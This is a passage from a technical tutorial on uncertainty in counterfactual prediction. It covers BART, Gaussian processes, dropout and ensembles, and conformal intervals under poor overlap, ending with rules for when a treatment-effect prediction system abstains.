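Cho and colleagues also compared a Gaussian process, a linear model and BART, the model Hill and Su used, which sums many small trees. They simulated 1,000 datasets, each with 500 cases and one feature. The feature ranged from −3 to 1 in treated cases and from −2 to 3 in untreated cases, so the groups overlapped only between −2 and 1. The true effect was 3 for every case.

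BART's intervals were almost the same length everywhere. They contained the true effect too often where the groups overlapped and not often enough elsewhere. The Gaussian process's intervals had about the right coverage in the overlap region, but outside it they widened so much that they contained the true effect too often. For a filter, intervals that are too wide are safer than intervals that are too narrow.

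However, the simulation favoured the Gaussian process because the true functions were sums of the same bell-shaped curves that its kernel uses. Quadratic functions are a harder test because they keep curving beyond the last record. In 500 datasets simulated from quadratic functions, coverage of the Gaussian process's 95 percent intervals fell to about 75 percent in places. Coverage of BART's intervals fell below 50 percent on one side of the data and below 25 percent on the other.

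*Bayesian Causal Inference* (2022) found the same pattern with 250 treated and 250 untreated cases. The single feature averaged 35 in the treated group and 60 in the untreated group, and the true effect was 5 everywhere. The three kinds of model gave similar results in the middle of the feature's range. Where overlap was poor, the Gaussian process's interval widened, BART's stayed about the same width, and the linear model's was narrower than BART's.

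The discard rules in the previous section depend on BART's uncertainty rising where overlap fails. In Hill and Su's example with 120 students, BART's intervals grew much wider above a pretest score of 40, where untreated students became scarce.

The difference probably comes from how the studies fitted BART. Hill and Su fitted one model to both groups, with treatment as a feature. Some treated students had scores as high as 60, so the trees could split anywhere up to that score. Where there were no untreated students, some splits grouped untreated predictions with treated students who had similar scores, and others grouped them with untreated students who had lower scores. These groupings imply different outcomes, so the posterior draws disagreed. In *Bayesian Causal Inference*, the model for each group used only that group's records. It could not split beyond the last record, so each draw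 stayed flat from there and the disagreement between draws stayed the same.

A rise in uncertainty also doesn't mean that the intervals are wide enough. Hill and Su report that their intervals covered the true effects well only until the score reached the region without overlap. *Addressing Positivity Violations in Causal Effect Estimation using Gaussian Process Priors* (2021) found in simulated data that the uncertainty of the Bayesian methods rose as overlap worsened. Where overlap was poor, however, a Gaussian process had larger standard deviations than Bayesian causal forests, a variant of BART with separate sets of trees for the baseline outcome and the effect. A single BART model may therefore rank a study's cases well enough to decide which to discard, even if its intervals are too narrow.

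Fitting one model to both groups does not help with a patient outside the range of all the records. For such a patient, it is useful to know that BART's prior approaches a Gaussian process as the number of trees grows. McCartan and Huang (2026) prove this in *Seeing the Forest for the Trees*, at least for trees that use the same split throughout each level. Under this prior, the correlation between two cases is the probability that a randomly drawn tree puts them in the same leaf (end-point).

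Suppose the youngest patient in the records is 18. Standard BART software places splits only within the range of the data, so no split on age can separate a nine-year-old from an 18-year-old. If their other features are the same, their correlation is 1 and the added variance, 1 − k², is zero. The prediction for the child is then exactly as certain as the one for the 18-year-old. If each tree instead had one split on age, equally likely to fall anywhere from 0 to 100, the two would land in different leaves 9 percent of the time. The correlation would be 0.91 and the added variance 0.17. Allowing splits outside the recorded age range would therefore make BART's uncertainty grow with distance.

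### Attaching a Gaussian process to each leaf

Wang, He and Hahn (2022), in *Local Gaussian process extrapolation for BART models with applications to causal inference*, leave the fitted trees unchanged and alter only the predictions outside the data. For each tree in each posterior draw, their method works as follows:

1. Find the leaf that the new case falls into, and the range of each feature among the training cases in that leaf. To limit the influence of outliers, the method uses a range that covers 95 percent of them.
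2. If the new case is inside the range, use the leaf's constant value as usual.
3. If it is outside, fit a Gaussian process to up to 100 training cases from the leaf and draw the prediction from it. Use only features that the tree split on to reach that leaf and whose range the new data exceed.
4. Add up the predictions from all the trees.

Repeating this for every draw gives an interval that widens with distance. A case can be inside the range for some trees and outside it for others, so the change at the edge of the data is gradual.

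Wang and colleagues tested the method on simulated data with ten features and 200 training cases. The 200 test cases were more spread out, and about half fell outside the training range. The intervals were designed to contain 90 percent of individual outcomes.

| True function | Coverage outside the range: standard | With Gaussian process | Interval length outside compared with inside: standard | With Gaussian process |
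|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 58.4% | 81.6% | +2% | +18% |
| Single index | 29.7% | 47.4% | +2% | +14% |
| Trigonometric and polynomial | 61.5% | 70.5% | +6% | +16% |
| Maximum of three features | 77.4% | 87.3% | +1% | +7% |

The repair improved coverage in every test, but coverage outside the range never reached 90 percent. Part of the improvement came from better predictions. With the linear function, the typical error outside the range fell from 3.5 to 2.5.

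The gains were smaller when Wang and colleagues applied the idea to treatment effects. They simulated 500 cases, about 40 percent of which were certain to receive one particular action. When the true effect varied between people, the repair raised coverage of the CATE from 76 percent to 77 percent in one setting and 79 percent in another. Another method, which switches to a smooth curve in regions without overlap, reached 96 to 97 percent, but its intervals were four to seven times as long. These figures average over all cases, so they don't show how either method performed specifically in the regions without overlap.

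The causal version also assumes that the effect doesn't change abruptly where overlap ends. This assumption is doubtful for a structural violation, because doctors often stop giving a drug at the point where they expect it to become harmful. The kidney limit in the Aldactone trial was one such boundary.

### Neural networks

Monte Carlo dropout has a basic weakness that a one-weight model makes visible. Suppose the prediction is w × x, and dropout keeps the input with probability q and divides it by q to preserve the average. Across repeated passes, the variance of the prediction is

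w²x² × (1 − q)/q

This formula doesn't include the number of records or their location, so these can affect the standard deviation only by changing the fitted weight w. With q = 0.9, the standard deviation is always a third of the prediction's size, whether the model was trained on 100 records or 100,000. In a gap between two groups of records, the standard deviation lies between its values on either side.

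Larger networks are more complicated, but this helps explain why Djupskås and colleagues (2025) found that dropout uncertainty stayed roughly flat across a gap in the data.

An ensemble has a better chance of detecting a gap, but how much its networks' predictions differ there depends on the networks' design. Far enough from the data, the predictions of a network of rectified linear units, the most common kind, follow a straight line in any given direction, while those of a network whose units level off become constant. If all the networks extrapolate in the same way, their predictions can agree even where no data support them.

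It is also safer to measure disagreement between networks in log-odds than in probabilities, because their probabilities can converge far from the data while their log-odds move apart. Suppose two networks both predict a 60 percent chance of recovery at the edge of the data. For each further unit of a blood test, one adds 0.05 to the log-odds of recovery and the other adds 0.10. Twenty units out, they predict 80 and 92 percent. A hundred units out, they predict 99.5 percent and almost 100 percent, a difference of less than half a point, although the difference in log-odds has grown from 1 to 5. A filter that measured disagreement in probabilities could therefore reject the nearer case and accept the more distant one.

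### How learned representations can hide a gap

Deep kernel models use a neural network to turn the features into new variables, called a representation, and apply a Gaussian process to them. This can work well for images or long medical records, where distances between the raw features mean little. But the uncertainty depends on distance in the representation, and the network can place a case unlike the training data close to it, so the uncertainty for that case can be too low.

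In the hospital example, no older patients with impaired kidneys took the drug, but 50 younger ones did. Suppose the network drops age because age adds little to its predictions of the recorded outcomes. The two groups then have the same representation, which hides the lack of data on older patients who took the drug. If 60 percent of the 50 treated patients recovered, the standard error of the predicted recovery rate on the drug is about 7 percentage points for both groups.

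A learned representation can also lose information about confounders, as noted earlier. Zhang, Bellot and van der Schaar (2020), in *Learning Overlapping Representations for the Estimation of Individualized Treatment Effects*, address both this loss and poor overlap with DKLITE, a deep kernel model that minimises the sum of three terms:

misfit to recorded outcomes + α₁ × counterfactual variance + α₂ × reconstruction error

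Counterfactual variance is the average uncertainty about outcomes under the action each case did not receive. Reconstruction error measures how badly a second network recovers the original features from the representation. Penalizing this error helps the representation retain information. The weights α₁ and α₂ set the importance of these two terms.

Both terms improved accuracy. On new cases in the IHDP benchmark, the error was 1.95 without them, 1.24 with only the variance term, 1.28 with only the reconstruction term and 0.65 with both. BART's error was 2.3. In a separate comparison, setting aside the 10 percent of cases with the highest DKLITE uncertainty reduced the IHDP error from 0.60 to 0.53 but hardly changed the results on two other datasets.

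The variance term makes it harder to use the model as a filter. Zhang and colleagues show in a small example that counterfactual variance can reveal a lack of overlap that standard measures of distance between the two groups miss. But training reduces this variance by moving counterfactual cases closer to recorded ones, so if the data contain a real gap, the model may learn a representation in which the gap disappears. The error bound behind DKLITE does not protect against this, because it contains the largest ratio between the two groups' densities, which is infinite if some kind of patient appears in only one group.

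The reconstruction term does not rule this out either, because a representation can preserve all the information and still distort distances. If the network divides age by 100, for example, a decoder can recover age exactly, but two patients 30 years apart are only 0.3 units apart in the representation. With the kernel settings used earlier, this reduces the added variance from 0.99 to less than 0.001.

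Distance-aware methods limit this distortion. For a representation φ, they aim to satisfy

L₁ × ‖x − x′‖ ≤ ‖φ(x) − φ(x′)‖ ≤ L₂ × ‖x − x′‖

with L₁ above zero, so that cases far apart in the original features stay apart. *On Feature Collapse and Deep Kernel Learning for Single Forward Pass Uncertainty*, whose IHDP results appeared in the previous section, takes this approach. If L₁ is very small, however, the constraint allows almost as much distortion as having none. Like the distance tests described earlier, the model also has to treat the records for each action separately.

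A team using any learned representation should therefore also check overlap in the original features. If the team uses DKLITE for its accuracy, it can take the uncertainty for the filter from a second model that was not trained to reduce counterfactual variance.

### Models that predict a whole distribution

Some models, including DiffPO, predict a full distribution for each potential outcome instead of an average. This is useful when the risk of a very bad outcome matters, but the width of a predicted distribution doesn't show how much evidence supports it.

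Suppose untreated older patients with impaired kidneys stay in hospital for 10 days on average, with a standard deviation of 6 days. A model trained on thousands of their records should predict a wide distribution, and more records would not narrow it. For the same patients on the drug, the model might predict an average of 7 days with a standard deviation of 1 day, because the younger patients who took the drug all had similar stays. The data include no older patients with impaired kidneys who took the drug, so the model has extrapolated the narrow spread as well as the average.

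A filter that rejects wide distributions would reject the first prediction and accept the second. A team can separate noise from lack of evidence by fitting several distributional models of different designs and comparing them. If five models predict average stays on the drug of 5, 7, 9, 12 and 14 days, each with a standard deviation of 1 day, the averages have a standard deviation of 3.3 days, a sign that the models may lack evidence for this prediction. Comparing only the averages can miss disagreement about rare outcomes, so a team that cares about the chance of a stay longer than 30 days, for example, should compare the models' predictions of that chance.

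### Outside the data, the width comes from the prior

Return to the Gaussian process, and suppose we have n noisy records at the same point x₀. The variance at another point x is

1 − k² / (1 + σ²/n)

As n grows, σ²/n approaches 0 and the variance approaches 1 − k². Even unlimited data at x₀ leave this much uncertainty at x, and the amount depends only on the assumed correlation.

| Distance from x₀ | Remaining standard deviation if √b = 20 years | If √b = 40 years |
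|---|---|---|
| 10 years | 0.63 | 0.34 |
| 30 years | 0.99 | 0.82 |

A system that abstains when the standard deviation is above 0.5 will abstain for a patient 10 years from the data under the first setting but make a prediction for the same patient under the second.

With records at many points, a team can estimate b from how quickly outcomes change inside the data. Using that estimate outside the data requires assuming that outcomes change equally quickly there. *gpss*, the CRAN package for Cho and colleagues' method, has defaults for all three settings that a user would otherwise have to choose. This saves work, but the defaults then determine the width in regions where there are no records to check them against.

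The type of kernel also matters. Cho and colleagues studied background checks for handgun purchases after a Supreme Court ruling in June 2008, using data from earlier years to predict what would have happened without the ruling. In Vermont, many later observations fell outside the range predicted with a kernel that allowed a linear trend, which suggested an effect. Allowing quadratic growth as well widened the range so much that they could no longer rule out a continuation of the earlier trend. Choosing between the two kernels requires an assumption about how background checks would have changed without the ruling, and the data from before it provide little basis for that choice.

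*Bayesian Causal Inference* describes a view in which a quantity is only weakly or partially identifiable if its posterior still depends crucially on the prior in large samples. The recovery rate on the drug among older patients with impaired kidneys is such a quantity. A Bayesian model will always produce an interval for it, but the label "95 percent" doesn't mean that anyone has checked the interval against the outcomes of such patients.

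Priors can also be stronger than they look. *Bayesian Causal Inference* reports that, as the number of features grows, many ordinary priors imply near-certainty that there is almost no selection bias (the difference between the average outcome of those who received an action and the average if everyone had received it). The prior may then outweigh any amount of data. The paper gives this as one reason to include the propensity score in Bayesian analyses.

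If a patient is outside the data, the system should not present a statement such as "the effect is between −10 and 5 points" as confirmed by records.

### A short test before trusting a model

A team can create an artificial gap in its own data and see whether the model notices it:

1. Choose a group with good overlap, such as patients in their fifties with normal kidneys, and hide every treated patient in it. Refit the whole model, including any learned representation.
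2. Compare the uncertainty about this group's outcome on the drug before and after. It should rise clearly, and should exceed the uncertainty in neighbouring groups that still have treated patients.
3. Check whether the interval for the group's recovery rate contains the rate among the hidden patients. If there are 40 of them and 70 percent recovered, that rate has a standard error of about 7 points, so a small miss means little. Repeat the test with other groups, some in the middle of the data and some at its edge.
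4. Keep the model's settings fixed, copy every remaining record ten times and refit. The uncertainty in the gap should hardly change. If it falls by about two-thirds, the model is treating more records elsewhere as evidence about the missing patients.
5. Change the prior, for example by doubling √b or using a different network design, and count how many patients move from accepted to rejected or the other way.

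Dropout is likely to fail the second step. Linear and additive models are likely to fail the fourth, as are separate BART models if the gap is at the edge of the data. If a model fails either step, the team should detect gaps with propensity scores and distance tests instead of the model's uncertainty. If the fifth step changes the decision for many patients, the team should abstain for those patients unless a clinician can justify one prior over the other.

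Passing the test is weaker evidence than failing it, because the artificial gap is where doctors used both treatments, and outcomes there may follow the surrounding pattern. A real gap may exist because doctors expected the pattern to change.

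## Prediction intervals with coverage guarantees

Bayesian intervals have no guaranteed coverage outside the data. Conformal prediction adjusts the intervals of any model, even an inaccurate one, so that they contain a chosen share of new outcomes. It assumes nothing about how outcomes depend on the features, but it needs the new cases to resemble the cases used for the adjustment. Counterfactual prediction violates this condition because the patients who took a drug usually differ from the patients for whom a doctor wants a prediction.

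### Conformal prediction from scratch

Suppose a hospital gives every patient the same treatment and wants to predict how many days each will stay. The simplest method, split conformal prediction, works as follows:

1. Fit any model to some of the records and set aside 99 other patients for calibration.
2. Give each calibration patient a score, the absolute difference between the actual and predicted stay.
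3. Sort the scores and call the 90th smallest q.
4. For a new patient, report the predicted stay plus or minus q.

If the new patient comes from the same population as the calibration patients, the new score is equally likely to have any rank among the 100. It therefore has a 90 percent chance of being one of the 90 smallest, in which case the actual stay is inside the interval. If q is 4 days and the model predicts 9, the interval runs from 5 to 13 days. A less accurate model produces larger scores and wider intervals, but the coverage stays the same.

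With n calibration cases and a target coverage of 1 − α, q is the score with rank (1 − α)(n + 1), rounded up. The extra 1 counts the new case, whose unknown score is set to infinity. With eight calibration patients and a 90 percent target, the required rank is 9, but there are only eight calibration scores, so the interval is infinite.

Coverage can fall when the new cases come from a different population. *Conformal Prediction Under Covariate Shift* (Tibshirani, Barber and colleagues, 2019) tested this on 1,503 measurements of noise from aircraft wing sections. Intervals with a 90 percent target contained 90.2 percent of outcomes when the test cases came from the same population, but only 82.2 percent when some kinds of case were much more common in the test data. Giving more weight to the calibration scores of those kinds of case raised coverage to 90.8 percent.

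### Weights for counterfactual outcomes

*Conformal Inference of Counterfactuals and Individual Treatment Effects* (Lei and Candès, 2020) applies this weighting to potential outcomes. Only treated patients have scores for the outcome under treatment, so those scores have to be weighted to represent the whole population. By the formula given earlier, features x are Pr(A = 1)/e(x) times as common in the whole population as among treated patients. The numerator is the same for everyone and cancels out, so treated patients get a weight of 1/e(x). For the outcome without treatment, untreated patients get a weight of 1/(1 − e(x)).

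The new case also gets a weight, w(x), placed at an infinite score. Its share of the total weight is

w(x) / (Σᵢ wᵢ + w(x))

where the sum runs over the calibration cases. The method sets q to the smallest score at which the calibration cases' shares add up to 1 − α. If the new case's share is more than α, they never add up to that much, and the interval is infinite.

Suppose there are 100 treated calibration patients, of whom 80 have a propensity score of 0.8 and 20 have a score of 0.2. Their weights are 1.25 and 5, which sum to 200. With a 90 percent target, the results for three new patients are:

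| Propensity score | Weight | New case's share | Calibration weight needed | Interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 | 0.010 | 181.8 of 200 | Finite |
| 0.1 | 10 | 0.048 | 189 of 200 | Finite |
| 0.02 | 50 | 0.200 | 225 of 200 | Infinite |

The interval is finite if w(x) is at most α/(1 − α) times the sum of the calibration weights. Here that limit is 22.2, which corresponds to a propensity score of 0.045.

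Unequal weights also make q less stable, because it depends heavily on a few cases. Tibshirani and colleagues measure this with the effective sample size, (Σwᵢ)² / Σwᵢ². In the example it is 200²/625 = 64, so the 100 patients provide about as much information as 64 equally weighted ones.

### An infinite interval as a built-in abstention

An infinite interval gives no information about the outcome, so a system can treat it as an abstention. Unlike Crump's cut-off, this rule depends on the amount of data. With ten times as many calibration patients, the lowest acceptable propensity score falls from 0.045 to 0.0045. If the propensity scores are known, Lei and Candès's coverage guarantee holds even without overlap, because a patient with a score of zero gets an infinite interval, which always contains the outcome.

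An infinite interval always contains the outcome, so abstentions count as successes when coverage is measured over all patients. If 30 percent of patients get infinite intervals and overall coverage is exactly 90 percent, the finite intervals contain the outcome for 60 of every 70 patients who get them, or about 86 percent. A team should therefore measure coverage separately among the patients for whom the system makes a prediction.

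Like a propensity cut-off, the rule depends on the propensity model. If the model returns 0.15 for a patient whose true score is 0.02, the weight is 6.7 instead of 50 and the interval is finite. The nine-year-old from the earlier example may also get a finite interval, but the coverage guarantee applies only to new patients from the same population as the records.

Clipping large weights, which has the same effect as the bounding described earlier, can remove the abstention. With a cap of 20, the patient with a score of 0.02 has a share of 20/220 = 0.091, so the interval becomes finite. Souto and Diamantis (2026), in *Uncertainty Quantification for Topological Treatment Effects*, note that clipping loses the exact guarantee for the full population, and they bound the loss by the total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that the true and clipped weights assign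 to any group of cases.

For example, suppose 10 percent of patients have a score of 0.02 and the cap affects nobody else. Clipping reduces this group's weight to 40 percent of its proper value, so the group makes up 4.3 percent of the population that the weights represent, instead of 10 percent. The guaranteed coverage falls by the same 5.7 points, from 90 to 84.3 percent. The team could restore it by aiming for 95.7 percent, but α would then be 0.043. The patient's share of 0.091 exceeds that, so the interval would be infinite again.

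*Sharp training-conditional coverage for conformal prediction under covariate shift* (2026) develops a certified way to choose the clipping level, which is safer than choosing it by eye. Known limits on the outcome can also make intervals finite. If no stay can exceed 365 days, replacing an infinite interval with 0 to 365 keeps the guarantee, but the system should still abstain.

### Estimated propensity scores

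In ordinary medical records, the propensity scores have to be estimated. Lei and Candès prove that coverage is still approximately right in large samples if the model accurately estimates either the propensity scores or the outcome quantiles. Their method starts from a predicted range, such as the 5th to the 95th percentile, and adjusts it based on how far observed outcomes fall outside it. If the predicted range is already right, it needs almost no adjustment, so errors in the weights do little harm.

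On simulated datasets of 1,000 cases, 95 percent intervals from BART had the right coverage when outcomes were equally noisy for everyone, but too little when the noise varied with the features. Conformal intervals had close to 95 percent coverage in all eight settings. However, every propensity score was between 0.25 and 0.5, so these results provide little evidence about coverage under poor overlap.

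Tao, Zhou and Yang (2026), in *Impossibility of Distribution-Free Predictive Inference for Individual Treatment Effects*, ran a harder test in which the propensity score alternated between high and low values across a fine checkerboard of the feature space. Standard learners estimate this pattern badly. Every method in the comparison, including the most conservative, fell well short of its target coverage.

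### From one outcome to an individual effect

If a patient in the study took the drug, we know the outcome on the drug and need an interval only for the outcome without it. Subtracting that interval from the observed outcome gives an interval for the individual effect, with the same coverage.

Both outcomes are unknown for a new patient, so Lei and Candès's simplest method computes a 95 percent interval for each and takes the difference. If the intervals are 4 to 12 days on the drug and 6 to 14 days without it, the effect is between 4 − 14 = −10 and 12 − 6 = +6 days. Each outcome interval misses at most 5 percent of the time, so the effect interval misses at most 10 percent of the time. The effect interval is often much wider than necessary, and the higher target of 95 percent for each outcome also requires more data. In the earlier example, the patient with a propensity score of 0.1 has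 a share of 0.048, just below the new limit of 0.05, and q is the largest calibration score.

Lei and Candès also propose a nested method, which computes effect intervals for patients in the study and trains a model to predict the endpoints of those intervals from the features. One version adds a second conformal step and has a coverage guarantee if the first intervals have one. The other produces shorter intervals but has no guarantee.

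Tao and colleagues show how the version without a guarantee can fail. Suppose the two potential outcomes are independent, each have mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and cannot be predicted from the features. For a patient in the study, one outcome is known, so the exact 90 percent interval for the effect extends 1.645 on either side of its centre. The centres average zero, so a model of the average endpoints gives every new patient the interval from −1.645 to 1.645. But a new patient's effect is the difference between two unknown outcomes and has a standard deviation of 1.41, so the interval contains it only 75.5 percent of the time. More data would not help, because the intervals for study patients are already exact. Lei and Candès suggest widening the intervals slightly by predicting the 40th percentile of the lower endpoints and the 60th percentile of the upper ones, which raises coverage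 to 82 percent in this example.

### The impossibility theorem

Tao and colleagues prove that ignorability and overlap are not enough for a useful guarantee about individual effects. Suppose a method's intervals reach 90 percent coverage in large samples, uniformly over all populations in which ignorability holds and the propensity scores stay between c and 1 − c for some c above zero. In large samples, the intervals must then contain any number fixed in advance, even an effect of a million days, at least 90 percent of the time, and their average length grows without limit as the sample grows. If the method guarantees coverage at a fixed sample size, the intervals' expected length at that size is infinite.

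The intervals are useless because they must include almost any number almost every time. Infinite expected length would not be so bad by itself, since a method that abstains 1 percent of the time by returning an infinite interval also has it.

The main proof assumes that at least one feature is continuous, such as exact age. It has four steps:

1. **Remove overlap.** Take a population in which some patients never get the drug. With a tiny probability, reassign each patient's treatment by a coin flip. Overlap now holds, but most samples contain no reassigned patients and look the same as before. A method that works whenever overlap holds must therefore also work when it fails.
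2. **Remove ignorability.** Take a population with hidden confounding and divide age into millions of narrow bands. For each band, decide at random whether everybody or nobody in it gets the drug, with the chances and outcomes matched to the original population. Age now determines treatment, so ignorability holds. A sample will almost never contain two patients from the same band, so it looks just like a sample from the confounded population. The method must therefore also work under hidden confounding.
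3. **Fill in the missing outcomes.** Choose any number y. Set each treated patient's missing outcome to Y(1) − y and each untreated patient's to Y(0) + y. The records are unchanged, but every individual effect is now exactly y.
4. **Add up the length.** To have 90 percent coverage in this population, the intervals must contain y at least 90 percent of the time. The records are the same whatever y is, so this holds for every number at once. The expected length is the chance of inclusion added up over all numbers, which is infinite.

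The first step works because c can be arbitrarily small. The theorem covers methods that are not given a minimum propensity score. Tao and colleagues also prove that the expected length is infinite even when there are no features, because a sample can by chance consist entirely of untreated patients and so contain no information about outcomes on the drug.

### Guarantees that survive

In a randomised trial, where researchers set the propensity scores, Lei and Candès's intervals for a single potential outcome have guaranteed average coverage at any sample size, however bad the outcome model is. Subtracting one such interval from the other gives an interval for the individual effect that also has a guarantee, but it is usually too wide. The same method applies to data from a computer system that records the probability of each action it takes, if the system never relies on unrecorded information.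 When the propensity scores are estimated, the guarantee is approximate and depends on an accurate model of either treatment or outcomes.

Other methods make assumptions about the potential outcomes. Tao and colleagues' method assumes that the two outcomes are independent among patients with the same features and that the noise does not depend on the features. It fits models of the average outcomes to part of the data, such as half, and calculates their errors on the rest. It then pairs treated and untreated patients at random and uses the differences between their errors to estimate how much individual effects vary around the average. This gives the right coverage in large samples, but coverage fell below the 90 percent target in a simulation where the two outcomes had a correlation of −0.5. *Cross-World Assumption and Refining Prediction Intervals for Individual Treatment Effects* (2025)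 also narrows its intervals with an assumption about how the two outcomes are related.

Conformal meta-learners, introduced by Alaa, Ahmad and van der Laan (2023) in *Conformal Meta-learners for Predictive Inference of Individual Treatment Effects*, need a less obvious assumption. They replace each patient's unknown effect with a pseudo-outcome, a number computed from the records whose average is close to the CATE. A common choice is

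τ̂(x) + (A − ê(x)) / (ê(x)(1 − ê(x))) × (Y − μ̂_A(x))

where τ̂ is the estimated CATE and μ̂_A the predicted outcome under the action taken. Ordinary conformal prediction then uses the distance between the pseudo-outcome and τ̂ as the score. The intervals have the right coverage if these scores tend to be at least as large as the distances between the true individual effects and τ̂. Nobody can check this condition, because it depends on how the two potential outcomes vary together.

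Suppose 90 percent of patients take a drug, both outcomes have a standard deviation of 1, and all the models are exactly right. The formula multiplies a treated patient's error by 1.1 and an untreated patient's by 10. Most patients are treated, so most scores are small, and their 90th percentile is about 2.5. If the two outcomes are independent, an interval of ±2.5 around the CATE contains about 93 percent of individual effects. If their correlation is −1, it contains only about 80 percent.

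Alaa and colleagues prove that the intervals are valid when α is below a threshold. Tao and colleagues show that this threshold depends on the population and can be arbitrarily close to zero. The result therefore doesn't always cover the levels used in practice, although Delbianco and Tohmé (2026) describe it as sufficient for them in *Localized conformal inference for individual treatment effects*. In the example, the intervals fail at an ordinary 90 percent target. Tao and colleagues also simulated outcomes with a correlation of −1 and a propensity score of 0.9, and coverage was well below many of the targets they tried.

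### How average coverage hides failure in the sparse region

Even a valid coverage guarantee holds only on average over patients. Suppose a model's errors are normally distributed and three times as large in a sparse region that contains 5 percent of patients. If every patient gets an interval of the same width, set to give 90 percent coverage overall, the intervals will contain 92 percent of outcomes elsewhere but only 45 percent in the sparse region. Overall coverage does not show this, and few patients in the region received the rarer action, so there are few outcomes with which to check coverage there.

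Propensity weights correct the balance between regions but do not remove the problem, because most of the weight can still come from patients whose outcomes are easy to predict. Barber, Candès and colleagues (2019) explain in *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference* that no method can guarantee coverage for each exact set of features without assumptions about the population, and they look for weaker guarantees that are still useful.

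Delbianco and Tohmé calibrate locally, weighting each calibration case by its similarity to the new one, separately for treated and untreated cases. The similarity measure gives more weight to the features that matter most to the treatment effect. If a perfect match has a weight of 1, a 90 percent interval for one outcome is finite only if the weights under that action sum to at least 9. An interval for an individual effect combines two 95 percent intervals, so it is finite only if the weights sum to at least 19 under each action. Checking these sums directly tests whether there are enough similar cases under both actions, without a propensity model.

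The next table gives their results for individual effects in new cases. The simulations used 4,000 records and 20 features, with a target coverage of 90 percent. They divided the cases into tenths in several ways, such as by a feature or by the propensity score, and looked for the tenth with the lowest coverage.

| Method | Average coverage | Coverage in the worst tenth | Infinite intervals |
|---|---|---|---|
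| Two unweighted intervals | 98.1% | 86.9% | 0% |
| Lei and Candès, nested without guarantee | 87.3% | 57.9% | 0% |
| Conformal meta-learner | 94.5% | 62.3% | 0% |
| Local calibration | 99.3% | 98.0% | 4.7% |

The meta-learner exceeds the target coverage on average but misses more than a third of the effects in its worst tenth. Local calibration does much better there, and its intervals are finite and about as long as those of the first method. However, its high average coverage suggests that many are wider than necessary. When the task was to predict only the missing outcome of a case in the study, its coverage in the worst tenth was 71.4 percent, far below the target.

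The guarantee is approximate because similar cases can still have different errors. Delbianco and Tohmé prove that coverage at given feature values is at least the target minus a localization error, which measures how much the distribution of scores among neighbouring cases differs from the distribution at that point. A narrower neighbourhood reduces this error but contains fewer cases. On the small IHDP benchmark, the neighbourhoods had to be so wide that the method became the same as calibrating on everyone. The similarity measure can also fail as described for BART, by giving little weight to a feature that matters only where there are no data.

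A system that keeps learning after deployment can have the same problem with actions it rarely takes. *Counterfactual Online Conformal Prediction Under Adaptive Logging* (Qiao, Lin and colleagues, 2026) studies intervals that a system widens after each miss and narrows after each success. Average coverage stays on target because most feedback comes from common actions. But in one simulation, where the minimum probability of choosing an action was 0.001, a nominal 90 percent interval contained only about 42 percent of the outcomes for the worst-covered action. Qiao and colleagues correct this by dividing each recorded miss by the probability of the action taken. The correction requires known probabilities with a minimum above zero, and it works slowly for rare actions because an action with probability 0.001 produces only about 20 outcomes in 20,000 decisions.

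### A guarantee for the overlap population

Souto and Diamantis give a coverage guarantee for a population in which each kind of patient counts in proportion to e(x)(1 − e(x)). Treated calibration cases get a weight of 1 − e(x) and untreated ones a weight of e(x). No weight exceeds 1, so a 90 percent interval for the outcome under one action is finite whenever the calibration weights for that action sum to at least 9. The paper's outcomes are curves that summarise the shape of complex data, such as measurements of tumours, but the weights also work for ordinary outcomes.

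Overlap weights remove the built-in abstention, which is a serious drawback for an abstaining system. In the earlier example, the 100 treated patients' weights would sum to 32, and the new patient with a propensity score of 0.02 would have a weight of 0.98. That patient's share of the total weight is 0.03, so the patient now gets a finite interval. But the guarantee hardly applies to such patients, because they count only about a thirteenth as much as patients with a score of 0.5. The team therefore needs a separate filter to exclude them.

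### Features missing at the time of use

Research records often contain features that a doctor will not have when using the system. If such a feature affects both treatment and outcome, leaving it out of the training data introduces hidden confounding. *Debiased Machine Learning for Conformal Prediction of Counterfactual Outcomes Under Runtime Confounding* (Barnatchez, Josey and colleagues, 2026) uses all the features to correct for how doctors chose treatments, but builds intervals that depend only on the features the doctor will have.

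In their version of quantile regression, each training case that received the action gets a weight made up of two factors:

1 / Pr(action | all features) × (1 − κ) / κ

Here κ is the probability that a case with the available features comes from the training population rather than the one where doctors will use the system. If the action had probability 0.25 and κ is 0.2, the weight is 4 × 4 = 16. The method assumes that the available features account for any difference in potential outcomes between the two populations. Because the weights are estimates, coverage is approximate and isn't guaranteed at any particular sample size.

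Overlap has to hold on all the features, including those the system lacks. Suppose doctors never give a drug to patients with a bleeding disorder, and the system has no data on who has one. Patients with and without the disorder will get the same interval if their other features match, but the records support that interval only for patients without the disorder. A team should therefore ask doctors to check for such conditions before using the prediction.

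### Coverage for the action chosen

If a system uses its intervals to choose an action, what matters is coverage of the outcome under that action. Zheng and Jin (2026), in *Prediction Sets for Counterfactual Decisions*, point out that 90 percent coverage for each action separately does not guarantee 90 percent coverage for the chosen action.

For example, suppose the intervals for drugs A and B each have 90 percent coverage, but A's are too optimistic for one tenth of patients and B's are too optimistic for a different tenth. A system that picks the drug with the better-looking interval will tend to choose A for the first group and B for the second, so the chosen drug's interval could miss the outcome for 20 percent of patients. With five drugs, the figure could reach 50 percent.

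Zheng and Jin solve this problem by settling the choice of action before the final calibration. They assume a max-min rule, which picks the action whose interval has the best worst-case outcome. Their procedure divides the data into three parts. It uses the first to fit outcome models and the second to learn which action the rule will choose for each kind of patient. From the third, it keeps only the patients who received that action, weights each by the inverse of their probability of receiving it, and adjusts the intervals without changing the choice. If those probabilities are known, the interval for the chosen action has at least the target coverage on average. In simulations and on data from an email-marketing experiment, the procedure kept valid coverage and led to better decisions than existing methods.

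Calibration can use only cases in which past decisions agreed with the new rule. If doctors gave the recommended drug to 5 percent of patients, 2,000 calibration records would provide about 100 usable cases. A rule that departs from past practice more often therefore has less data to calibrate its intervals.

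## Setting the rule for abstaining

For each case, a system may now have a propensity score, a measure of distance from the records and an interval for the effect. It still needs a rule for using these to decide whether to answer or abstain, and a way to tell the user why it abstained.

### Three reasons to abstain

The data may contain too few similar cases. For example, none of the hospital's older patients with impaired kidneys took the drug, and its records include nobody similar to a nine-year-old.

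In other cases, the hospital has plenty of relevant records, but the sign of the effect is unclear. If 100 of 200 similar patients took the drug, and 61 percent of them recovered compared with 60 percent of the others, the hospital can't tell whether the drug helps.

Hidden confounding may also explain an apparent effect. If doctors gave the drug mainly to patients who looked strong, and the records don't include frailty, treated patients would recover more often even if the drug did nothing.

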